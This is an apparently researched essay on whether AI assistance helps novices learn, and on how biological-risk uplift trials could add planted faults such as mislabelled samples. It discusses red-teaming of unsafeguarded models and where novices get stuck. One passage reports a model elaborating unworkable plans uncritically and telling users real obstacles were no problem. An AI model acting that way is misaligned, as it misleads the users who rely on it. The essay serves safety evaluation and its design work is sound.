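Experiments on learning are more relevant to novices, and random assignment makes them easier to interpret. In Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), nearly 1,000 high school pupils practised maths problems and then took an exam on the same material without any help. All the pupils had their notes and textbook while practising. Some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others had a version that teachers had helped design as a tutor. According to PsyPost's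 *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a school in Turkey in four 90-minute sessions.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports the results, and the table compares them with those of pupils who had no AI.

| AI during practice | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
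| Tutor that gave hints but not answers | 127% more | About the same score |

The researchers think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The tutor avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than pupils with only a textbook, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. So how well people perform with an AI can be a poor measure of what they have learned from it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pupils with AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

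In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something new at work. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. The programmers had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

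Participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People with AI scored lower at every level of previous programming experience. They were not significantly faster, but all 26 finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI. A trial that measured only task completion would therefore have favoured AI without revealing the loss of understanding.

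How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and described six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
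| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows did as well as the group without AI, averaging about 69%, while the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. But participants chose how to work with the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the study, says that this part of the analysis does not establish cause.

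The last row is the closest to borrowed judgement, because the AI found the faults and the person applied the fixes. The four people in this group were the slowest and learned the least, though the group is very small and they may have turned to the AI because they were already struggling. Still, these results give no evidence that people learn to diagnose problems by watching an AI do it.

AI may also affect how long people keep trying. In Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group worked through 12 maths problems with AI and a control group worked through them without it. Both groups then did a few more problems without AI. The AI group gave up less often during the first 12 problems, but solved fewer of the later ones than the control group and skipped more.

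Part of that difference may come from whom the researchers excluded. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could reach three by submitting the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have retained weaker participants than the comparison group. If the effect on persistence is real, though, AI can get an impatient person through months of work only while it stays available. Amodei counts impatience as a possible protection against misuse, and on this evidence an interruption in access could restore some of that protection.

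*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that these trials do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Liu and colleagues, like Shen and Tamkin, tested people almost immediately, without giving them months to catch up. The trials show that people learned less from a short period of work with AI, not that they could not learn the skill later.

### People who did learn from AI

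Other experiments have found that AI improves how well people perform without it. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical students to judge from chest scans whether a lung growth was cancerous. After a shared lecture, half the students watched a 25-minute lesson in which the lecturer explained an AI's markings on ten real cases, and the other half watched a lesson without the markings. All the students then judged 30 new scans. Half of each group could see the AI's markings and its estimate of the chance of cancer, which made four groups of 84.

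The score combined accuracy with confidence and could range from −300 to 300. Among students who had no AI during the test, those who had trained with it scored about 22 points higher. Among students who had trained without AI, those who had it during the test scored about 60 points higher. Students who had AI during both training and the test scored highest.

This is good evidence that an AI can teach beginners something they retain after it is switched off, at least for the next 30 scans. But the training was very different from using a chatbot, because an expert lecturer guided the students through each of the AI's markings. Students who had AI only in training also missed more of the actual cancers than students who never had AI, although they raised fewer false alarms.

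Among students who had AI during the test, those who had also trained with it overruled its correct diagnoses 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who had not. Both groups overruled its wrong diagnoses about two times in three. Training with AI therefore made students more willing to accept its correct diagnoses but no more likely to accept its wrong ones.

The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment were only 13 points more likely to reject a wrong verdict than a correct one. The gap was much larger for both groups of medical students, at 44 points without AI training and 50 with it. The AI's display may explain this, since it gave the AI's confidence as a percentage and outlined the growth on the scan, so students could look at the same evidence. A chatbot's paragraph about a failed experiment usually includes neither a confidence level nor the evidence.

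Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added about another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated their scores. Such rule-breaking is common; in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

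*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some of the benefit of AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it. Less educated participants improved modestly, and there was no sign of harm to anyone. The researchers avoid calling this learning because the follow-up came straight after the main task and did not require people to use the same skills on a new problem.

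Gains at work are harder to interpret. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI helped call centre workers resolve 15% more problems on average. That figure could reflect what the workers learned, what the AI did for them, or both. Shen and Tamkin also cite research that described AI as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who lost their new data science abilities when they lost access to it.

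These studies disagree less than they seem to, since people used the AI differently in each. Pupils who could get answers from an ordinary chatbot without working anything out learned less, while medical students who had to judge each scan themselves after someone explained the AI's reasoning to them learned more. Results for an AI that gives hints seem to fall in between. But the studies also differ in subject, length and type of AI, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference in learning is due to how people used the AI.

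### How people learn to adapt

Most of these tests asked people to repeat the kind of task they had just practised, so they measured something closer to routine expertise than to the ability to change a procedure. The main exception is the set of debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz.

A 2009 experiment looked at adaptation more directly. Researchers asked graduate students and undergraduates to diagnose a series of patients using a large amount of information. Neither group had medical training, but the graduate students had more experience of managing and analysing data. All the graduate students took time to organise the information in their own way before diagnosing any patients. The undergraduates did this only after the researchers had made their usual way of working impractical. People with a well-organised version of the information made better diagnostic choices.

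People can adapt in response to trouble or in advance of it. The less experienced students needed trouble to prompt them. The experiment is consistent with the idea that people first adapt when forced to, and that doing this enough eventually teaches them to adapt beforehand. It does not prove this, since it compared different people at one point in their lives. The difference could also arise because people who like to organise things first are more likely to go to graduate school.

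If beginners adapt because they run into difficulty, an AI that removes the difficulty could also remove their reason to adapt. Shen and Tamkin explain their results this way. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably made them better at debugging. The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts also ran into many errors and fixed them independently, and they scored about as well as people without AI.

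But struggle does not seem to be the only way to learn. The two programmers who let the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result scored highest, and the medical students learned from scans that an AI had already marked. Like the programmers who fixed their own errors, these people had to make sense of something. Two programmers are weak evidence, but that would explain why the programmers who handed the debugging to the AI scored so poorly, even though they took the longest.

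An AI cannot remove most of the difficulty of laboratory work, because a person still has to do the handwork. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed often but had trouble learning from it. A beginner learns very little from a failure without finding its cause, which is usually harder at a bench than in a computer program.

When it is unclear why a procedure failed, an AI could explain what each likely cause would look like and suggest a way to tell the causes apart. The novice could then learn from a failure that would otherwise have taught them nothing. But the AI could just as easily write a new procedure, which the novice would follow without learning what was wrong with the old one. Which of these happens depends largely on what the novice asks for. A mistaken explanation would do harm for longer than a mistaken instruction, because the novice would apply it to the next problem.

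Rousse and Scapini (2026) are more hopeful that a new kind of skill will replace the old one. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, they compare developing expertise the usual way to climbing a ladder, and using generative AI to taking an elevator straight to the higher floors. They think people who work this way can become good at directing an AI and judging what it produces. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song with AI tools in an afternoon. He thinks she learned to guide the tools and to tell when the lyrics expressed what she meant, though not to compose.

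She could hear the song, though, and she knew what she wanted it to express. A novice with a tube of clear liquid may be unable to tell whether the work has succeeded. Rousse and Scapini themselves worry that AI is eroding the entry-level jobs in which people develop judgement. They want apprentices to learn with AI under human mentors, whom a novice working alone or in secret does not have.

### When the AI never leaves

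In most of these studies, researchers take the AI away to test what people have learned. A motivated person with a dangerous aim would keep using it, so a poor score without AI matters less in their case than it would for a pupil facing an exam. Gaps in their learning would hinder them only when the AI couldn't give them the help they needed.

Some invented numbers show how large that handicap might be. Suppose one person hands every problem to the AI and can fix only 10% of problems alone. Another asks for explanations along the way and has learned to fix 40%. Suppose also that both can tell when the AI's answer has not worked, and then try for themselves. If the AI solves a share $a$ of the problems and the person can fix a share $s$ of the rest, the share of problems that get fixed is

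$$a + (1 - a)\,s$$

| | AI solves 95% of problems | AI solves 50% of problems | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who hands everything over | 95.5% | 55% | 10% |
| Person who has learned | 97% | 70% | 40% |

Learning raises the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points when the AI is very reliable, but by 15 points when the AI solves half the problems. If the AI is very reliable on routine problems but solves only half of new failures, people who learned nothing will look almost as capable as those who learned for as long as the task follows the written procedure. On a task with five new failures that all need fixing, a person who hands everything over to the AI would then succeed 5% of the time, compared with 17% for a person who has learned.

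Better models reduce the value of learning if they improve on new failures as well as on routine problems. But the formula probably understates the value of a person's own skill, because it assumes everyone gets equally good help from the AI. The medical students who had trained with AI made better use of its correct advice, so skill can matter even when the AI is available and correct.

Motivated novices won't necessarily learn from a task, because wanting to finish it is different from wanting to learn from it. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as possible, and although the programmers knew a quiz was coming, about a third of those with AI let it write all the code for at least one task. Someone who needs to succeed only once has even less reason to study. But a person whose experiment has failed twice has a strong reason to find out why, and these short studies don't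 reproduce that situation.

Competitive programming provides a little evidence about people with a reason to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the researchers associate with AI came with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two major contests that test people without AI. The researchers think these contests mainly select people who were already using AI to support their practice instead of replacing it. If they are right, some determined people learn well with AI, but wanting to succeed is not enough to make everyone use it that way.

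The length of the work also matters. These experiments gave people minutes or hours with an AI, while a laboratory project lasts for weeks and repeats the same basic steps many times. A novice will get plenty of practice at the handwork, because the AI cannot do it for them, but can leave every diagnosis to the AI. After two months, they might handle samples competently and still be unable to work out why an experiment had failed. Casner and colleagues' pilots also had sound manual skills and weaker diagnosis, even though they had once learned to diagnose failures.

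## Testing unexpected conditions in uplift evaluations

A novice who can handle samples but cannot work out why an experiment failed will look capable in any test where nothing fails. In explaining why it tests its models on biology, Anthropic said that a website "cannot provide real-time assistance" to someone struggling with an unfamiliar process, whereas an AI might. Troubleshooting help is therefore a large part of what could make AI more dangerous than the internet. But most of the tests with human participants that informed Anthropic's recent decisions are done on paper, so they include no experiments that could fail.

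### Plans that nobody carries out

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes the model's abilities and safeguards. For one test in the card, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, none of them weapons specialists, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published piece of work with a virus. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

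Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the earlier Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. The average score was 64% of the available points with Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone. That is a large gain, but the control group was very small. The protocols written with Mythos Preview still had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and even the best had two. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

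Differences of about one critical failure may not mean much. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times, with extra tools, and it averaged 4.0. By this measure, the biologists did not detectably improve on the model's work.

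Anthropic warns that there is a wide gap between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out. A flawed protocol may still work, because a person at the bench may find and fix some of its mistakes. The table gives the chance that the whole procedure works, assuming that every critical failure stops the work unless the user fixes it and that the user is equally likely to fix each one.

| Chance of fixing each mistake | Protocol with seven | Protocol with four |
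|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 6% |
| 80% | 21% | 41% |
| 90% | 48% | 66% |

Moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview cuts the mistakes in a plan from about seven to about four. This raises the chance of success by about 5 percentage points for someone who can fix half the mistakes, and by about 20 for someone who can fix four in five. A written trial counts the mistakes in the plan but doesn't measure how many the user could fix.

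### Ratings from experts

Much of the other evidence comes from red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. They rate the help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The median biology expert gave Mythos Preview a 2, the rating for help that saves an expert meaningful time.

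In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports the same median for Mythos 5.1. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With only three raters, the result depends heavily on which experts Anthropic asked.

Users' ratings of an AI may also be less reliable outside their own field. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful in the subjects they knew least. One cautioned that this might be partly because people have trouble recognising errors in an unfamiliar subject. If so, the people who most need an AI's judgement will also tend to overrate it, and asking them how much it helped is a poor substitute for testing it on a problem.

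For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also ran a planning exercise with no established method to follow. Five biologists with PhDs, each teamed with experts in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher because the specialists could spot technical details, including a trade-off that the model had not mentioned. However, the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

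This is encouraging evidence that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper and for people with PhDs. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Anthropic instead reports that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 contains the same kind of evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. People may be poor judges of how much a model helps. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, yet the trial found no significant benefit.

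### Trouble by accident

Problems do arise in these exercises, but they are unplanned. In another test of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with PhDs each had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario. The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Mythos 5.1 tended to offer optimistic plans and tell users that real obstacles were not a problem, but it readily revised the plans when challenged.

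Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. This is close to the sceptics' claim that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. Some of Anthropic's science fellows, who joined the red teaming for the first time, also found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

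Anthropic gives no counts for either observation. Each participant brought different ideas and ran into different errors, so nobody could say how often a beginner would have missed a mistake that an expert caught. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance what is wrong and give everyone the same problem. OpenAI comes closer to this with its troubleshooting questions and simulated laboratory, though these test models rather than people.

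### Thresholds that depend on judgement

Anthropic no longer waits for proof that a model has reached its lower threshold, which covers known weapons and people with basic technical training, before applying the corresponding safeguards. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has reached the threshold, so it treats the model as if it had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 takes the same approach.

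A trial with novices would therefore be unlikely to change whether Anthropic applies those safeguards. It could still show how much harm might follow if someone got past them, or whether Anthropic could safely relax some of them. For either purpose, a trial that followed only the written procedure could mislead, because a real attempt may run into problems the procedure doesn't cover.

The higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, has changed. In April, a model met it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview card that many models already met a very literal reading of this wording, because they make such teams more productive in general. Under the later wording, a model must be able to replace scarce human experts for a well-resourced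 team.

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the change, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic was wrong to call the change a clarification. The first point seems right. Whether the change is reasonable depends on whether a shortage of top specialists is what holds such teams back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes suggests this is not the only obstacle, since good specialists still struggled to combine their work and adapt it to a new site.

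Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher threshold because the model's new ideas were weak, its strategic judgement and technical calibration were poor, and it made mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic reached the same decision for Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of these weaknesses, and later for Mythos 5.2.

Most of these weaknesses become serious when a team has to choose between untested approaches or work out why one has failed, but would matter much less to someone following a proven method. Whether a model reaches the higher threshold therefore already depends on how well it performs without a proven method to follow, but the evidence on this is mostly expert opinion.

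*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but criticises how much that conclusion relies on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts. It recommends more experts and developing automated tests for the steps where real attempts would get stuck.

Mowshowitz also agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2, but wants to know what result would have changed it. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The two measures suggest different conclusions, and Anthropic has not set a threshold on either that would change its decision. It did set one for red teaming in April, which required at least three experts, and at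 least a third of the experts, to give the model a 4. Mowshowitz suspects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failings, and doubts that this method would detect the change in advance.

### Making a task go wrong on purpose

The Los Alamos researchers make the clearest published proposal for adding unexpected problems to a laboratory trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They were trying to solve a different problem, which was that people without AI did fairly well on the task, partly because experts helped anyone who was stuck. This left little room for AI to make a difference. The researchers would prefer a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, but they think finding a realistic one would require testing candidate tasks on a great many volunteers.

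One proposal is to take a task that fits the threat and make it harder by limiting time, providing incomplete supplies or mislabelling samples. A deadline makes the task harder, but the written steps still work. Missing supplies change the local conditions, so participants have to find a substitute or another method. A mislabelled sample causes a failure that no document explains, and participants may first have to realise that the label is wrong.

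The researchers want obstacles that would be hard to diagnose without AI. That makes sense for a trial meant to detect uplift, but it builds in an assumption that AI will help with the diagnosis. If everyone does only the version with the obstacle and the AI group comes out ahead, nobody can tell whether AI helped more or less than it would have without the obstacle. If both groups fail, the obstacle may have been too difficult for any beginner.

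Researchers in other fields have already created most kinds of off-script condition, so a laboratory trial would not have to start from nothing.

| Condition | How to create it | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed local conditions | Provide incomplete supplies | Novices (Los Alamos proposal) |
| Changed local conditions | Put the equipment in a state where the procedure fails | Engineering students |
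| Known failure | Put an obvious mistake into a published method | Experts and AI models, in written questions |
| New failure | Mislabel samples | Novices (Los Alamos proposal) |
| New failure | Switch off the warning system, then make instruments fail | Airline pilots |
| Wrong advice | Make four of every 20 AI verdicts wrong | Tutors |
| Loss of the AI | Take the chatbot away before an exam | School pupils |

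Casner and colleagues' test with pilots is also a useful model for scoring, because they scored noticing a fault, finding its cause and keeping control of the aircraft separately. Scoring novices with an AI the same way would show whether they needed a better diagnosis or had never asked for one.

The Los Alamos researchers want several people to observe independently, with a clear rule for when an observer may step in. That rule is especially important after a planted fault, because help from an observer would spoil the test.

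An observer must still be able to stop something dangerous. The researchers' first requirement is that no likely mistake creates a hazard, even if the instructions forbid that mistake. In a test with mislabelled samples, some participants will believe the wrong label, so the task must be safe for people who act on it.

For some threats, adding difficulties to the task also makes the test more realistic. The researchers suggest that for a lone person with few skills and resources, uplift might simply mean finishing the task without new equipment and with limited, poor supplies. By that definition, a trial in a fully stocked laboratory measures how well the person would do with advantages they would not have.

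### Four groups instead of two

To find out whether AI's help holds up when a task departs from the written procedure, researchers have to compare people with and without AI both on tasks that follow the procedure and on tasks that don't, which makes four groups. In the invented example below, the help disappears completely when the task departs from the procedure.

| | With AI | Internet alone | Gain from AI |
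|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted task | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Off-script task | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The gain from AI help is 20 points smaller when the task departs from the written procedure than when it follows it. Comparing the internet groups' scores shows how much of any fall comes from the task being harder.

This comparison needs many more people than an ordinary trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly

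$$n = \frac{7.85 \times \sum p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect, $p$ is a group's success rate, and the sum includes every group in the comparison. The term $p(1-p)$ measures how much chance affects a group's result. The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.

For the scripted task alone, the sum has two terms of 0.24, so each group needs about 94 people, for a total of about 188. To test for collapse, the sum has four terms of 0.24, because chance affects all four success rates. Each group then needs about 188 people, and there are four groups instead of two, so the trial needs about 752 people, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues' trial.

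The complete loss of AI's help in this example is easier to detect than a partial loss. If AI still added 10 points when the task departed from the written procedure, the difference to detect would be 10 points instead of 20, and the trial would need about 3,000 people.

A trial also cannot measure a collapse in AI help on a task where AI gives no help to begin with. In Hong and colleagues' trial, growing cells was the most promising task for such a test, but a new trial would need about 1,500 people to detect the complete loss of the 14-point gain on that task.

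### Getting by with fewer people

Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each person attempt both the scripted and the off-script task. They still assign AI at random, giving it to half the participants for both tasks and to the other half for neither. People who do well on one task will tend to do well on the other, so comparing each person's two results cancels out much of the variation between people.

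How much this saves depends on the correlation between the two results. The table is for the same 20-point collapse.

| Correlation between a person's two results | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 376 |
| 0.3 | 264 |
| 0.5 | 188 |

If each person's results on the two tasks are uncorrelated, the trial needs half as many people but the same laboratory time, because 376 people doing two tasks each make 752 attempts. Any further reduction requires a positive correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a trial designed to detect a collapse in uplift needs no more people than the ordinary two-group trial, though each person does two tasks.

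The order of the tasks is a problem, however. If everyone starts with the scripted task, they have some practice before the second. That would cancel out if both groups learned equally, but experiments with programmers and school pupils suggest that people who let an AI do the thinking learn less. The AI group might then do badly on the second task because it learned less from the first, and it would look as though the AI had stopped helping.

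Starting everyone with the off-script task has the opposite problem, because people who have just dealt with a hidden fault will look for another. Researchers can have half the participants start with each task and check whether the order matters, but a trial just large enough to detect collapse would give only a rough answer.

Scoring partial progress also makes small improvements easier to detect. Researchers who record only who passed can't distinguish participants who nearly passed from those who never got started. If performance follows a bell curve and half of participants pass, a pass-or-fail trial needs about 1.6 times as many people to detect a small improvement as one that uses the full scores. When only 5% pass, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, it needs about 4.5 times as many.

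But a higher score is useful evidence only if progress on early steps leads to success later. In that trial, people with AI got further on most steps but did not finish the core tasks more often. A trial of whether AI help holds up when the procedure fails could easily find the same pattern, where AI helps people reach the fault but not get past it. Researchers therefore need to score performance before and after the fault separately.

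These tests also need enough participants to reach the planted problem. On the DNA task in the same trial, only 40 of the 153 participants reached the intermediate mark, so a problem planted after that point would have tested at most those 40. The Los Alamos researchers recommend independent segments, which avoid this because everyone can start each one with sound materials.

Splitting a task into segments also has a drawback. For example, a baker who gets fresh dough at every stage never has to deal with the results of poor kneading. Mistakes that surface several steps later are among the hardest to trace, and a segmented task leaves them out unless researchers deliberately start participants with something already wrong.

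### Are planted faults like real ones?

Faults that researchers invent may be easier, harder or stranger than the ones people would meet in practice. Researchers also have to be able to score the answers, so a planted fault has a known cause and usually a fix, while real failures sometimes have neither. Tests that use planted faults could therefore overstate how often people recover from real ones, with or without AI.

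The measured benefit of AI can also depend on which faults the evaluation includes. Suppose AI adds 30 points to a novice's chance of fixing a documented fault and 5 points for an undocumented one. The average gain is 27.5 points if nine in ten of the tested faults are documented, and 17.5 if half are. Nobody knows which mix is closer to what a novice would meet, so a separate result for each type of fault is more useful than the average.

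Records of real attempts, such as the notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial, are a better source of faults to test than researchers' imaginations. The AI in the Los Alamos study gave wrong advice about particular machines, so the researchers argue that a trial should use the equipment that the people of concern would have. An assistant might do well with a machine that thousands of people discuss online and badly with an old or unusual one.

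Keeping conditions unexpected is harder. A participant who has found one mislabelled sample will check every label from then on, so an eight-week trial can use each kind of surprise only once or twice per person. Participants may also warn one another. The Los Alamos team kept its volunteers apart to prevent copying, and separating participants would also keep a fault secret for longer.

Researchers also need participants' informed consent, but telling people that something may be wrong makes them more alert to faults. A general warning probably has little effect on the results, because anyone attempting difficult laboratory work alone will expect problems. If researchers warned specifically that labels may be false, the study would test whether participants can confirm a fault rather than whether they notice it.

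People who have been warned about possible faults may also see faults that aren't there, so some participants need a task with nothing wrong in it, as in a test of bad advice. If the materials were at fault in every task, an AI that blamed them for every failure would appear to perform very well.

Once researchers publish a fault and its solution, later models may also learn the answer in training, and repeating the trial would then test the model's recall. For this reason, Anthropic uses unpublished data in an automated test of biological design. Researchers running a laboratory trial could likewise keep some faults unpublished, though outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether those faults were fair.

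### Keeping up with new models

A trial that takes many months to prepare and eight weeks to run cannot inform the release of each model. Four leading AI models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial, and the pace has not slowed since. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, then announced the next upgrade on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

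Righetti, who wrote about the trial for METR, proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks still reflected how much AI was actually helping people. A trial with an off-script condition could also test whether a model that scores well on questions about failed experiments helps a beginner whose experiment has failed, which today's benchmarks don't show.

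The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards, though it will have accepted a few months of higher risk. Righetti acknowledges that nobody can do this once a model's weights are public. For those models, the evidence has to come before release, when there is least time to collect it.

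Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so researchers can easily add another model once they have recruited participants. The main shortage is of people who can organise such a trial, and Righetti wants funders to build permanent teams.

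That argument applies less well to testing for collapse. Adding a model to the list participants can choose from costs little, but adding an off-script condition takes more people or more of each person's time. At the first trial's average cost per participant, a trial with 752 people would cost over $9 million. The actual cost would probably be well below that, since fixed costs would not grow in proportion, but it would still be a large sum to spend twice a year.

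Some of the results would stay valid longer than others, which could reduce the cost. Righetti values the first trial partly because it established what novices can do without AI, which people had strongly disagreed about. How much worse novices without AI do when a task departs from the written procedure probably changes slowly too, because it depends on people and procedures. If researchers already knew both success rates without AI exactly, the earlier example would need only two groups of 94 people, both with AI, instead of four groups totaling 752.

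Reusing old results can skew the comparison, because participants may differ from year to year, and so may what "the internet alone" includes. A small new control group in each trial would reveal large changes, though it could miss moderate ones.

Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants join as new models come out. This would suit a period when governments or developers needed constant evidence. Surprise would be harder to maintain, however, because former participants could talk about the faults they had met, so the researchers would need to keep introducing new faults.

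A trial run soon after a model's release may also understate what people could eventually do with it, because other companies may need months to build useful tools around it. Safeguards take time to develop too, so Righetti advises developers to build and test them before a trial shows that they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would lead them to use those safeguards. Thinking about those results in advance would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2. Righetti's example of a result that would matter is a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. If a trial had an off-script condition, developers would have to decide which task that figure applied to, because a 15-point gain would be much less alarming if it appeared only when nothing went wrong than if it persisted when a sample was mislabelled.

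### Who should see where novices fail?

A detailed account of where novices get stuck and which problems an AI helped them solve would be useful to developers, but it could also show someone with bad intentions what to practise and what to ask. The risk is larger when tests depart from the written procedure, because those tests are meant to find where people fail.

The Los Alamos researchers noticed that people were likely to fail where they had to use the AI and the equipment together, and they see these points as places to put safeguards. They suggest that a model might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. That could hinder some misuse, but it would also inconvenience students who don't have a manual, and it would do little against someone who could find a video of the same machine.

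Much of what an evaluator needs to publish is not sensitive. The share of people who noticed a fault, asked about it and recovered shows whether AI help holds up when a task departs from the written procedure, without revealing how to do the task. But when the task resembles dangerous work, the step that stopped most people and the question that got them past it are sensitive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its general assessment of the dangers from its models, has a section on what it redacts and why.

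Redaction makes it harder for outsiders to check the conclusions. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision object that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks for that model, although it gave outside groups a version to test for other risks. They recommend giving an independent assessor all the unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions, and letting the assessor publish its conclusions. SecureBio has already done such an assessment for one of Anthropic's risk reports. An assessor with that access could examine the faults in an off-script trial, judge whether they were realistic and fair, and publish that judgement without describing the faults.
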